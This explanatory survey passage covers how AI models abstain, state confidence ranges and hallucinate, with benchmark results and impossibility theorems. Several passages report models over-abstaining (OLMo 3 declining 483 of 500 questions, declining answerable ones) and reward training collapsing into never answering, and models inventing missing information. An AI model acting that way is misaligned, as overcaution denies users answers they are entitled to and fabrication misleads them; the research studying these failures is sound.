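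Allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often a system abstains. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives a general method for minimising abstentions when the learner may make up to a fixed number of mistakes and the list of possible rules is finite. Its setting reduces to KWIK if no mistakes are allowed, and to the older "mistake-bound" model, which counts only errors, if the learner can't abstain.

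Suppose there are 100 possible rules for answering yes-or-no questions, and exactly one is right. A learner that must never be wrong can answer only when all the remaining rules agree. Each time it abstains, it learns the true answer, but that may rule out only one rule, so it may have to abstain 99 times.

A learner that may make one mistake can follow the majority whenever fewer than ten rules disagree with it, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention then rules out at least ten rules, so at most nine occur before the mistake. The mistake leaves at most nine rules, which can lead to another eight abstentions, for a total of 17. A learner that may make six mistakes never needs to abstain, because it can always follow the majority, and each mistake rules out at least half of the rules. Allowing one mistake instead of none reduces the worst case from 99 abstentions to 17, which helps explain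 why a demand for perfect reliability can make a system abstain so often.

### How well current models abstain

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without stating its weight. The researchers tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and measured how often each abstained when it should. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

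Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a set of medical ones. Larger models were barely better, even when the researchers compared versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When the researchers deleted the information needed to solve a problem, the models often made it up. Some expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer.

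A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain improved the results without causing many unnecessary abstentions. The models tested are now old, so the numbers are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Nguyen and colleagues tested newer open models and looked inside them for the source of the problem. Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every word it could write. They compared the highest score among words that begin an answer with the highest among words that begin an abstention, such as "unsure". The higher of the two matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. By this measure, the models favored answering about 30% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones.

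They then turned the models' internal components down or off to see which ones affected the choice. In the median model, about 5% did. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the choice. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion about reasoning models, finding internal signs that a problem was unsolvable even when the model did not abstain.

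Strengthening the components that favour abstaining, by up to three times, lowered wrongful answers from 30% to 20% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. The trained probe cut wrongful abstentions to 13% and made more correct decisions overall, which suggests that the models contain useful information that they do not fully use when deciding whether to answer.

Moon tested whether models follow a stated confidence threshold, t, using 1,000 short questions and the open-rubric wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The main test covered twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, all twelve scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. On a subset of 500 questions, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased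 abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

The models could have ignored the threshold t because they could not estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. To check this, Moon gave them that probability, so they only had to compare it with t. On a scale from 0 (ignoring t) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rates on ordinary questions still hardly changed with t. The four leading commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as t rose, but still too little.

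Applying the threshold outside the model gave better control. Moon corrected each model's P(True) using questions with known answers, and returned an answer only if the corrected value was above t. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line.

| t | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Accuracy of answers | Coverage, external threshold | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
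| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the external threshold, coverage falls as t rises, as it should. The system scored clearly higher with it at t = 0.5, mostly because it answered many more questions, but the difference was small or uncertain at higher values of t. The correction also used labels from the same set of questions. When Moon made the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining.

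The "I abstain" line can also easily make a model too cautious. At t = 0.5, one model, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions, although about 155 of its answers would have been correct. Answering all 483 would have been worse, since only about a third of the answers were correct, but with a better estimate of its confidence the model could have given some of the correct ones. In the small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, two models told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient declined one of ten questions they had enough information to answer.

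### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to decide better when not to answer, instead of adding a filter. In reinforcement learning, a model tries replies and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn rewards. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, just as a test with L = 0 does. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a possible effect of this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, but reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers made it worse.

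A three-way reward (for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers) instead uses the same scores as a test with a penalty L for wrong answers. This risks teaching the model to abstain on every question. If it starts out getting 20% of the training questions right and L = 1, answering earns −0.6 on average, so it can raise its average reward immediately by never answering. It then gets no feedback on which of its answers would have been correct. With a penalty below 0.25, answering would earn more than 0 on average, so a developer could begin with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves.

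Moon's review of earlier work cites a case of this collapse that Che and colleagues reported in 2026, and two attempts from 2025 to train models to respond to a stated threshold or penalty. Wu and colleagues included t in the prompt during reinforcement learning, but the model's decisions remained insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better and beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. Separate models may suit a company with one fixed use, but are less practical for a general chatbot whose users face different stakes.

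A calibration reward scores the confidence that a model states, and the decision whether to answer comes in a later step. One common version subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.33 for stating 30%. The model does best by stating the true probability, and each user can then apply their own threshold t.

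A model can still earn a decent reward by stating its average accuracy every time. Moon saw a similar problem when training OLMo 3 to state its confidence more accurately, although the training used examples rather than rewards. In two of three runs, the trained model stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. This reduced its overconfidence but made its stated confidence useless for deciding which questions to answer. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values.

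Moon also trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. The model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that had not appeared in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and it withheld about 95% of the correct answers whose estimated probability was above 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question raised the share it answered from 1% to over 90%, so the caution it had learned depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

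Training on four thresholds instead of two, with more examples, made the model answer a steadily smaller share of questions as the threshold t rose. It did better than always abstaining at the new thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but still not at 0.75, and the same short instruction again made it answer almost every question. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on only two thresholds, did better than always abstaining at 0.75, though Moon tested it with a single training run on 500 questions.

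## Answering with a range instead of a single value

When a system's confidence is too low for an exact answer, it can give a coarser one, which is more likely to be true, instead of abstaining. Suppose a system assigns a 40% probability to a film having come out in 1994 and a 95% probability to it having come out in the 1990s. At an error penalty of L = 3, "1994" scores −1.4 on average and abstaining scores 0. If the grader gives half a point for the right decade, "in the 1990s" scores 0.325 on average, which makes it the best of the three.

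Answering with a range also lets the system, rather than the grader, set the tolerance. A grader who accepts any year within five of the reference answer has chosen κ, but a system that answers "between 1990 and 1999" sets how far off it may be through the width of its range. If the system states 90% confidence in such ranges, no more than about one in ten should miss the true answer. Anyone who collects enough of them can check that error rate.

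### Knowing a range without knowing the value

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson describes Mr Magoo looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches (about 17 metres) tall. Magoo can't judge its height to the inch, so he doesn't know that it is 666 inches tall, but he does know that it isn't 10 or 1,000. A simple model of this inexact knowledge gives him a fixed margin for error. If the margin is 60 inches, the most he knows is that the height is between 606 and 726 inches. An exact figure would go beyond what he knows, even if it happened to be right.

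Stating such a range is harder than knowing that the height lies within it. The range is centred on the true height, which Magoo does not know, so he can't tell exactly where it ends. Williamson supposes that whenever Magoo knows something, he also knows that he knows it. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. He also knows that if it were 1 inch tall, he could not rule out 0, because he can't distinguish heights an inch apart. Since he knows that he can rule out 0, he can conclude that the tree is not 1 inch tall either. The same reasoning then rules out 2 inches, 3 inches and eventually 666, the true height. Williamson therefore concludes that people can know something without knowing that they know it. This means that even a careful person may misjudge how wide a range to give.

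Mahtani (2008) objects in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* that Williamson's argument fails when the quantity would have the same value in all similar situations. The square root of 2 is plausibly an example, since it could not have been slightly larger than it is, yet someone may know only that it lies between 1.4 and 1.5. The objection is to Williamson's general explanation, not to the ordinary observation that people can know a range without knowing the value.

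### Rounding the time

People also give coarse answers when they could easily give exact ones. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber report three experiments in which someone asked strangers in Paris and Lille for the time. If nobody rounded, about 20% of the answers would be multiples of five minutes, so they estimated the share of rounders from the excess over 20%.

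| Situation | Answers | Estimated share of rounders |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue watch | 49 | 97% |
| Digital watch | 38 | 57% |
| Plain request | 44 | 94% |
| Asker says his own watch is wrong | 42 | 49% |
| Asker's appointment is 16 to 30 minutes away | 40 | 97% |
| Asker's appointment is at most 14 minutes away | 59 | 75% |

Reading the exact time off a digital watch is easier than rounding it, so laziness can't explain why more than half of the people with digital watches rounded. Van der Henst and colleagues argue that speakers round to make the answer easier for the listener to use. Habit could also explain some of the rounding, but not why people rounded less when the person asking needed to set a watch or had an appointment soon.

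If someone says "It's 3:10" at 3:08, most listeners would accept the answer because they assume a tolerance of a few minutes. Experiments suggest that speakers adjust this unstated tolerance to the listener's purpose. Written numbers follow a similar convention, which SimpleQA's original grading rule relied on in accepting any answer that rounds to "120k". The convention fails when the reader can't tell whether the writer rounded. A range avoids that problem by stating the limits.

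### Accuracy against informativeness

Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, propose that people choosing a range weigh accuracy against informativeness. A wider range is more likely to be accurate but tells the listener less. If people cared only about being right, they would always choose the widest range available. Yaniv and Foster examined this trade-off in three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference.

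Memory researchers have studied how people choose the precision of their own answers. In an earlier model by Morris Goldsmith, Asher Koriat and a colleague, people give the most precise answer that meets their standard of confidence. Someone who wants to be 90% sure would say "in the 1990s" if they were 95% sure of the decade and 40% sure of the year. The model works less well for people who know very little, because it predicts that they would give answers such as "some time in the last thousand years".

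Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added a second standard in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), that an answer must also be informative enough. With moderate or good knowledge, a person can find an answer that meets both standards. With poor knowledge, no answer does, because any answer precise enough to be informative is too uncertain. Participants could make their answers as coarse as they liked, but they often gave informative answers that failed their own standard of confidence, especially when they knew little. The results also suggest that people use "don't know" to escape this conflict when that option is available. Coarse answers therefore complement abstention but do not replace it, since they help a person who knows the decade of an event but not one who doesn't even know the century.

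### A theory of good guesses

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives a formula for the trade-off. In its example, Latif is choosing between four law schools. Judging by past applicants, there is a 38% chance that he will go to Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. Both "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are reasonable guesses. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, even though it is slightly more likely to be true than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%).

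Their formula for the expected value of a guess is

P × J^Q

where P is the probability that the guess is true, Q is the share of possible answers that it rules out, and J (at least 1) measures how much the guesser values being informative. A false guess is worth 0. The table applies the formula at three values of J.

| Guess | P | Q | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
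| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.25 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As J rises, the best guess becomes more specific. "One of the four" is best only when J is below about 1.67. It resembles abstaining, since it is certain to be true and rules out nothing. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never best, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as many schools and is more likely to be true.

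In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts the general idea of a trade-off but argues that this formula violates plausible constraints on good guesses, and develops an alternative. In *Better permissible guesses*, Linnemann and Azhar (2024) propose a simpler account that does not use the theory of epistemic utility behind the formula.

*A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) raises a problem for theories of good guessing. The best single-school guess about where Latif will go is "Yale", but the best guess about whether he will go to Yale is "no", because there is a 62% chance that he won't. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that the best guess depends on the question. But a rational inquirer's guesses should also be consistent with each other, and these two are not. A chatbot that always gave its best guess could contradict itself in the same way, even if what it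 knew hadn't changed.

The formula also works poorly for dates. Suppose an event happened in one of 100 possible years. "The 1990s" already rules out 90% of them, and "1994" rules out 99%, so the exact year adds little to Q. With the probabilities from the film example (95% and 40%), "1994" becomes the better guess only when J exceeds about 15,000. In the law school example, "Yale" is the best guess once J exceeds 10.25. The same J can't represent the same preference for detail in both questions.

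### Scoring the width and the miss

All false guesses are worth 0 in this theory, whether they miss by one year or by fifty. That seems reasonable for law schools, but for numbers the distance matters. The interval score, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, counts both the width of a range and the distance of any miss:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside the range

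Lower scores are better. Here α is the permitted share of misses, so a 90% range has α = 0.1, and each year by which it misses adds 20 points to its score. The table shows the scores of three 90% ranges for the year of an event.

| Range | Score if the truth is 1995 | Score if the truth is 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 1996 | 2 | 122 |
| 1990 to 2000 | 10 | 50 |
| 1900 to 2100 | 200 | 200 |

A wide enough range always contains the truth but tells the user nothing, so ranges can't be judged by coverage alone. Coverage here means the share of ranges that contain the truth, not the share of questions answered. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench* that a model could achieve perfect coverage by always giving a range from minus infinity to infinity. Its interval score would be infinitely bad. In the table, the range from 1900 to 2100 contains the truth in both cases but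 scores worse than either of the other ranges, even when they miss.

The factor 2/α makes it best to give an honest range. Extending the upper end by one year always adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 20 points if the truth lies beyond it. Extending it is therefore worthwhile as long as the truth has more than a 5% chance of lying beyond it. The same applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side and contains the truth 90% of the time.

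Suppose again that a system's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 units. A range of 6.6 units either side of its best guess contains the true value 90% of the time and scores 16.5 on average. A range of 4 units either side scores worse, at 21.3, because it misses too often, and a range of 12 units either side scores 24.1 because it is too wide.

The width of a range is only a rough measure of how useful it is. If a doctor wants to know whether a patient's kidney filtration rate is below 60, a range of 80 to 120 is enough to answer the question despite its width. A range of 58 to 62 isn't, because it includes values on both sides of 60. When the purpose is known, a range is informative enough if every value in it leads to the same decision.

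People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and the usual explanation is overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster (1997) suggest that people narrow their ranges partly to be informative, and argue that researchers should judge estimates partly by how well they serve the people who receive them. A blog post co-written by Mandelkern makes a similar case against treating narrow ranges as proof of overconfidence. If they are right, asking for a "90% range" does not fully reveal how sure someone is unless that person knows that a miss would have serious consequences.

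### Coarser answers from language models

Language models often answer in more detail than they can get right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so every date was wrong but the year was right each time. An ordinary test would record only three errors, even though the model can apparently get the year right.

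GRANOLA-EQ measures partial knowledge using 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For example, "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England" are all correct answers to the question of where Fiona Lewis was born. An answer is accurate if it matches any level, and a separate score gives more credit for finer detail.

One method samples several answers to a question and has a language model write down what they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. In a test with PaLM 2-M, a Google model, about 50% of ordinary answers were wrong. Prompts that allowed "I don't know" and the new method both reduced this to between 35 and 37%. With the prompts, the model abstained on up to 20% of questions and gave correct but less specific answers to about 5%. With the new method, it abstained on 7% and gave such answers to 20%. The method therefore produced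 a correct, less specific answer to many questions that the model would otherwise have answered wrongly or not at all.

These models are now old, and the gains partly depend on what counts as an answer. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could say "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. In a check of 124 questions, all the added answers were true, but about 6% of the examples included an uninformative answer, such as "a music label" when the question asked which music label represented a singer.

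*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) combines vaguer answers with a statistical guarantee. The method samples many answers, groups those with the same meaning and starts with the largest group. It then adds similar groups step by step, and a language model writes a claim to cover each resulting set. If a model mostly answers "2020" when asked when Brexit happened, but sometimes "2019" or "2016", the method adds 2019 before 2016 because 2019 is closer to 2020, even if 2016 came up more often. As in the conformal methods described earlier, held-out questions determine how much of the sample a claim must cover to meet the permitted error rate. The method treats abstaining as the extreme case, in which the claim is so vague that it rules out nothing.

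*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a simpler way to make longer texts less specific, which is to remove unreliable claims until the rest meets the target. This can work for a biography, but not for an answer that consists of one date, because removing the date would leave no answer.

Jiang and colleagues report that their approach made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. Their accuracy measure deliberately does not penalise vagueness, so the result shows that a model can be right more often by claiming less, not that the smaller model knew more. A fair comparison also needs a score for how informative each answer is.

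### How often models' ranges contain the truth

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked language models for ranges on rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The answers are powers of ten, so a model only has to get close to the right number of digits. Across several small commercial models, ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time.

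Asking GPT-4o-mini for more confidence hardly made its ranges more likely to contain the true value. They contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. When the researchers instead built ranges from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, the figures rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. The model's probabilities therefore contained better information about its uncertainty than its written ranges did.

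Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it uses only part of the possible answers each time and leaves out the extremes. This would explain why coverage stays flat when the requested confidence rises, but they present it as a hypothesis, and other explanations could also fit.

They also corrected the ranges with held-out questions. The method measures how far the truth fell outside each range, then extends both ends of every new range by the amount that would have made the required share of the old ranges contain the truth. If that amount is 2 powers of ten, a range of 10⁵ to 10⁷ becomes 10³ to 10⁹. This brought coverage close to the requested level. At 99%, the average interval score fell from about 293 to 119, so the reduction in misses more than made up for the extra width. But the correction widens the ranges for easy and hard questions by the same amount, so it does not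 teach a model which of its ranges need to be wider.

Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 larger and newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search older news articles before giving a 90% range. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance would move a well-calibrated model's result by only about 2 points either way. Errors in the reference answers could explain even Gemini's shortfall only if about 12% of the answers were wrong.

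The researchers scored the ranges on a logarithmic scale, so a range of 100 to 200 has the same width as one of 1 million to 2 million. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6%) but a clearly better score, which suggests its ranges were narrower or better placed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges but covered only 68% of the answers. Coverage alone would not show whether a model's ranges are too narrow or are wide but in the wrong place.

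All 11 models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were worse, so the widths partly reflected which questions were hard. The ranges still weren't wide enough, particularly for large numbers. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of correct answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since this test may come closer to 90%.

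The models also did better when the prompt specified a confidence level. When it asked for a range without specifying 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 74% to 67%. Their scores also worsened, from 7.3 to 11.4 and from 7.0 to 10.7 respectively. A user who asks only for "a range" is therefore likely to get one that is too narrow, with no stated error rate to check it against.

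## What no system can guarantee, and at which tolerance

Better training could widen a model's ranges or help it choose when to abstain, but it cannot remove every failure, because mathematicians have proved that no computer program can meet certain demands. Each proof depends on how much error the demand allows, so a limit that holds at one tolerance may not hold at another.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

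The main theorem of Bastounis and colleagues is about questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently, such as "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" A system reasons consistently if it can handle every equivalent wording of a question. They call the theorem the Consistent Reasoning Paradox and prove it at a tolerance of κ = 0.1, for problems that need only basic arithmetic.

If each problem comes in a single wording, some program answers all of them correctly. But if the same problems can come in any equivalent wording, every program that always answers will hallucinate on infinitely many of them. No program can reliably detect these errors either, because detecting them is strictly harder than solving the problems. The theorem also shows that a program can accept every wording and never be wrong if it has a time limit and says "I don't know" when time runs out.

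Recognising the same question in different words is a sign of intelligence, but it also makes the system fallible. In a talk abstract, Hansen (2026), one of the researchers, connects this to Turing's remark that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent.

Wording can matter this much in arithmetic because there are many ways to specify a number. Someone can write one half as "1/2", as "0.5" or as "the number that this program computes". Suppose the program outputs better and better approximations of 1/2 while it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If it ever finds one, it moves its output slightly above 1/2. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Anyone can therefore compute this program's number as precisely as they like, but nobody knows whether it equals 1/2.

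### The dosage problem near a tie

The dosage problem from earlier shows how such a number can defeat a program. What follows is a simplified illustration, not the full proof. The task is to choose two treatment times, x₁ and x₂, neither of them negative, that minimise x₁ + x₂ while delivering a total dose of 1:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1

Here a₁ and a₂ are the doses per second. With a₂ fixed at 1/2, the best plan depends on whether a₁ is above or below 1/2.

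| a₁ | Best plan (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| 0.501 | (1.996, 0) |
| 0.5 | any split of 2 seconds |
| 0.499 | (0, 2) |

Suppose a program can learn a₁ only by requesting approximations, each within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value for whatever n it specifies. If a₁ is exactly 1/2, every approximation it receives may be 0.5. A program that always returns an answer has to stop requesting approximations at some point, say after n = 20. Those approximations show only that a₁ is within about a millionth of 1/2. A number slightly above or below 1/2 could have produced the same approximations, and the program would have returned the same answer. To be correct in both cases, that answer must be within κ of both (2, 0) and (0, 2), or very nearly.

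This is impossible at κ = 0.1, because x₁ would have to be at least about 1.9 and also at most 0.1, and it is still impossible at κ = 0.9. If the error is the larger of the errors in the two times, the plan (1, 1) is exactly 1 away from both (2, 0) and (0, 2). Once κ reaches 1, a program can therefore output (1, 1) whenever it can't determine which treatment is faster, and this obstacle disappears. Researchers in this field call the tolerance at which such an obstacle ends a "breakdown epsilon". Here it is 1, but it would be about 1.41 with straight-line distance.

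Like any absolute tolerance, the breakdown point depends on the units, so it falls from 1 to 1/60 if the times are in minutes instead of seconds. It also grows with the size of the problem, rising to 10 seconds if the patient needs ten times the dose.

A patient might not mind receiving the "wrong" plan. When a₁ is 0.501, the plan (1, 1) takes 2 seconds instead of 1.996 and delivers 0.1% more than the required dose. It would be acceptable if the tolerance applied to the total time and dose rather than to the two separate times. The exact split matters more if the treatments have different side effects.

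Even a program that can read the code producing the approximations will fail on some input. For any such program G, someone can write a trick program that supplies a₁ and, in the background, runs G on the question that uses this a₁. The trick program returns 1/2 until G answers. If G's plan gives the first treatment at least 1 second, the trick program then moves a₁ slightly below 1/2, which makes (0, 2) the only correct plan. Otherwise it moves a₁ slightly above 1/2, so that G should have used only the first treatment. Either way, G is wrong by about 1 or more. If G never answers, it fails by running forever.

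The trick program must refer to its own code to put the question to G, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that it can. Varying the program, for example by adding useless lines, gives infinitely many questions that G fails. The final value of a₁ is an ordinary fraction, and G might well have solved the problem if someone had written that fraction down.

The same tie makes errors hard to detect. Suppose a program outputs (0, 2) and the reference answer is (2, 0). If a₁ is above 1/2, the program is wrong, but if a₁ equals 1/2, both plans are correct. A checker that reads increasingly accurate approximations of a₁ will eventually detect that a₁ is above 1/2 if it is, but can never confirm that a₁ equals 1/2. Knowing one correct answer is therefore not always enough to tell whether a different answer is also correct.

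Bastounis and colleagues also show that a system may answer some problems correctly without being able to give a correct explanation. For example, if a₁ is the Goldbach number, (2, 0) is a correct plan whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, because that number is never below 1/2. But (0, 2) is correct only if the conjecture is true, so a system that chose it could be right without anyone being able to explain why.

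A program that may abstain avoids these errors by answering only when the approximations show which treatment is faster. If a₁ is 0.51, approximations within 2⁻⁸ are always enough. If a₁ is 0.5001, the program may need approximations within 2⁻¹⁵. At exactly 1/2, the program abstains however long its time limit is, even though every split of the 2 seconds would be correct.

### Problems solvable to one digit but not the next

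The paradox builds on earlier proofs that a problem can be solvable at one tolerance and impossible at a slightly smaller one. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, studied linear programming, a family of optimisation problems that includes the dosage problem. They also assumed that programs receive their input as approximations of any desired precision. They showed that for some sets of problems, no program can reliably compute K correct digits, meaning an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ, although some program can compute K − 1. The table shows their result for K = 3.

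| Tolerance κ | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | solve every problem in the set quickly |
| 0.01 | solve every problem, but with no limit on how long it may take |
| 0.001 | no program solves every problem |

A smaller dose shows how requiring one more digit of accuracy can make a possible task impossible. If the patient needs a total dose of 1/200, the two competing plans are about (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). The plan (0.005, 0.005) is within 0.01 of both, but no plan is within 0.001 of both. This example doesn't show the difference in speed.

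Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved a similar result for training AI systems in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. They showed that for some problems a good network exists, but no training procedure can find one that is accurate to K digits. A procedure can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need. It can reach K − 2 digits with an amount of data fixed in advance.

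Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić choose K and then construct problems to match it, so their results do not mean that every optimisation problem has such a limit. Ordinary software solves linear programs every day, and they treat the success of computation in practice as something for theory to explain.

### Why being right most of the time does not help

Both works allow programs to make random choices. K digits remain out of reach even if a program only has to succeed with probability above 1/2 on each problem.

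Suppose a program flips coins while it works and has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly. A second program can go through every possible sequence of flips, record the answer each one produces, and stop when one answer has more than 50% of the total probability. The wrong answer has at most 40%, so the second program is always right. Therefore, if no program can always be right, no program can have a 60% chance of being right on each question.

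Hansen similarly claims that a future AI that surpasses human intelligence could rewrite itself to become certain if it were more than 50% sure. The coin-flipping argument shows how this can be true in principle, but the method can be extremely slow, because 100 coin flips give about 10³⁰ sequences to check.

The argument also uses probability over a system's random choices, which is different from a chatbot's stated confidence. A calibrated chatbot that is 60% sure of someone's birthday may still give the same wrong date whatever random choices it makes. Running through all of those choices would not correct the mistake, so the theorem does not turn a calibrated 60% into certainty.

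### Questions that a system without errors must leave unanswered

Abstaining prevents errors but leaves some questions unanswered. Imamura studies this trade-off for yes-or-no questions, where the tolerance κ has no role. His example is a formal theory, such as the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Some sentences are provable from the axioms, others are refutable (their negation is provable), and some are neither. He shows that no program that always replies with "yes", "no" or an abstention can answer every provable or refutable sentence correctly. If it never gives a wrong answer, it must abstain on some of these sentences.

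A standard self-reference argument shows why. For any such program, one can write a sentence in the language of arithmetic that amounts to "the program answers 'no' to this sentence". The axioms are strong enough to verify any finite run of a program, so if the program answers "no", the sentence is provable and the answer is wrong. If it answers "yes", the sentence is refutable and the answer is also wrong. If it abstains, it avoids an error but leaves a settled question unanswered, because the sentence can still be refuted by running the program and showing that it did not answer "no".

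A program that may run forever, like the two-list search described earlier, can answer every settled sentence by searching through all proofs. With a time limit, it always replies but misses the settled sentences whose shortest proofs are too long to find in time. Imamura also proves that the trade-off returns for a harder class of questions, even when endless runs are allowed.

The limit does not apply to every formal theory. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the elementary theory of the real numbers each have a method that correctly answers every question. Imamura notes that the existence of such a method does not show whether a deployed language model will use it. He presents his result as an application of known theorems, not as a new one, and says that it does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

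### Counting errors and measuring how often they occur

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, within a single setting, a system can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. The table compares the errors that the theorems allow.

| Result | What the system must avoid | Errors allowed | Conclusion |
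|---|---|---|---|
| Bastounis and colleagues | missing by more than κ, or never answering | none | impossible without abstaining |
| Imamura | wrong answers, and abstaining on settled questions | none | impossible |
| Xu and colleagues | any mismatch with one true function | none | impossible |
| Suzuki and colleagues | answers outside an acceptable set | any share above 0 | possible with enough data |
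| Kalai and colleagues | plausible falsehoods | no fixed limit | a lower bound on the rate for some models |

Xu and colleagues use diagonalisation, a method that chooses the correct answers so that every model gets something wrong. They list all possible language models and all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is chosen to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later one. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the result, showing that a single choice of correct answers can make every model wrong infinitely often, even when each question has more than one acceptable answer.

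The correct answers in this argument can lack any pattern a computer could learn, and the argument does not account for how often people ask each question. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the rest has infinitely many wrong answers, but users would get a wrong answer less than once in a million questions.

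Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training procedure can bring the probability of error below any chosen level above 0, whatever the correct answers are. They assume that the training examples are all correct and come from the same mix of questions that users will ask. As in PAC learning, there is a small chance of drawing an unlucky set of examples, in which case the probability of error may stay above the chosen level. A developer who knows roughly how long questions tend to be can work out in advance how many examples are enough.

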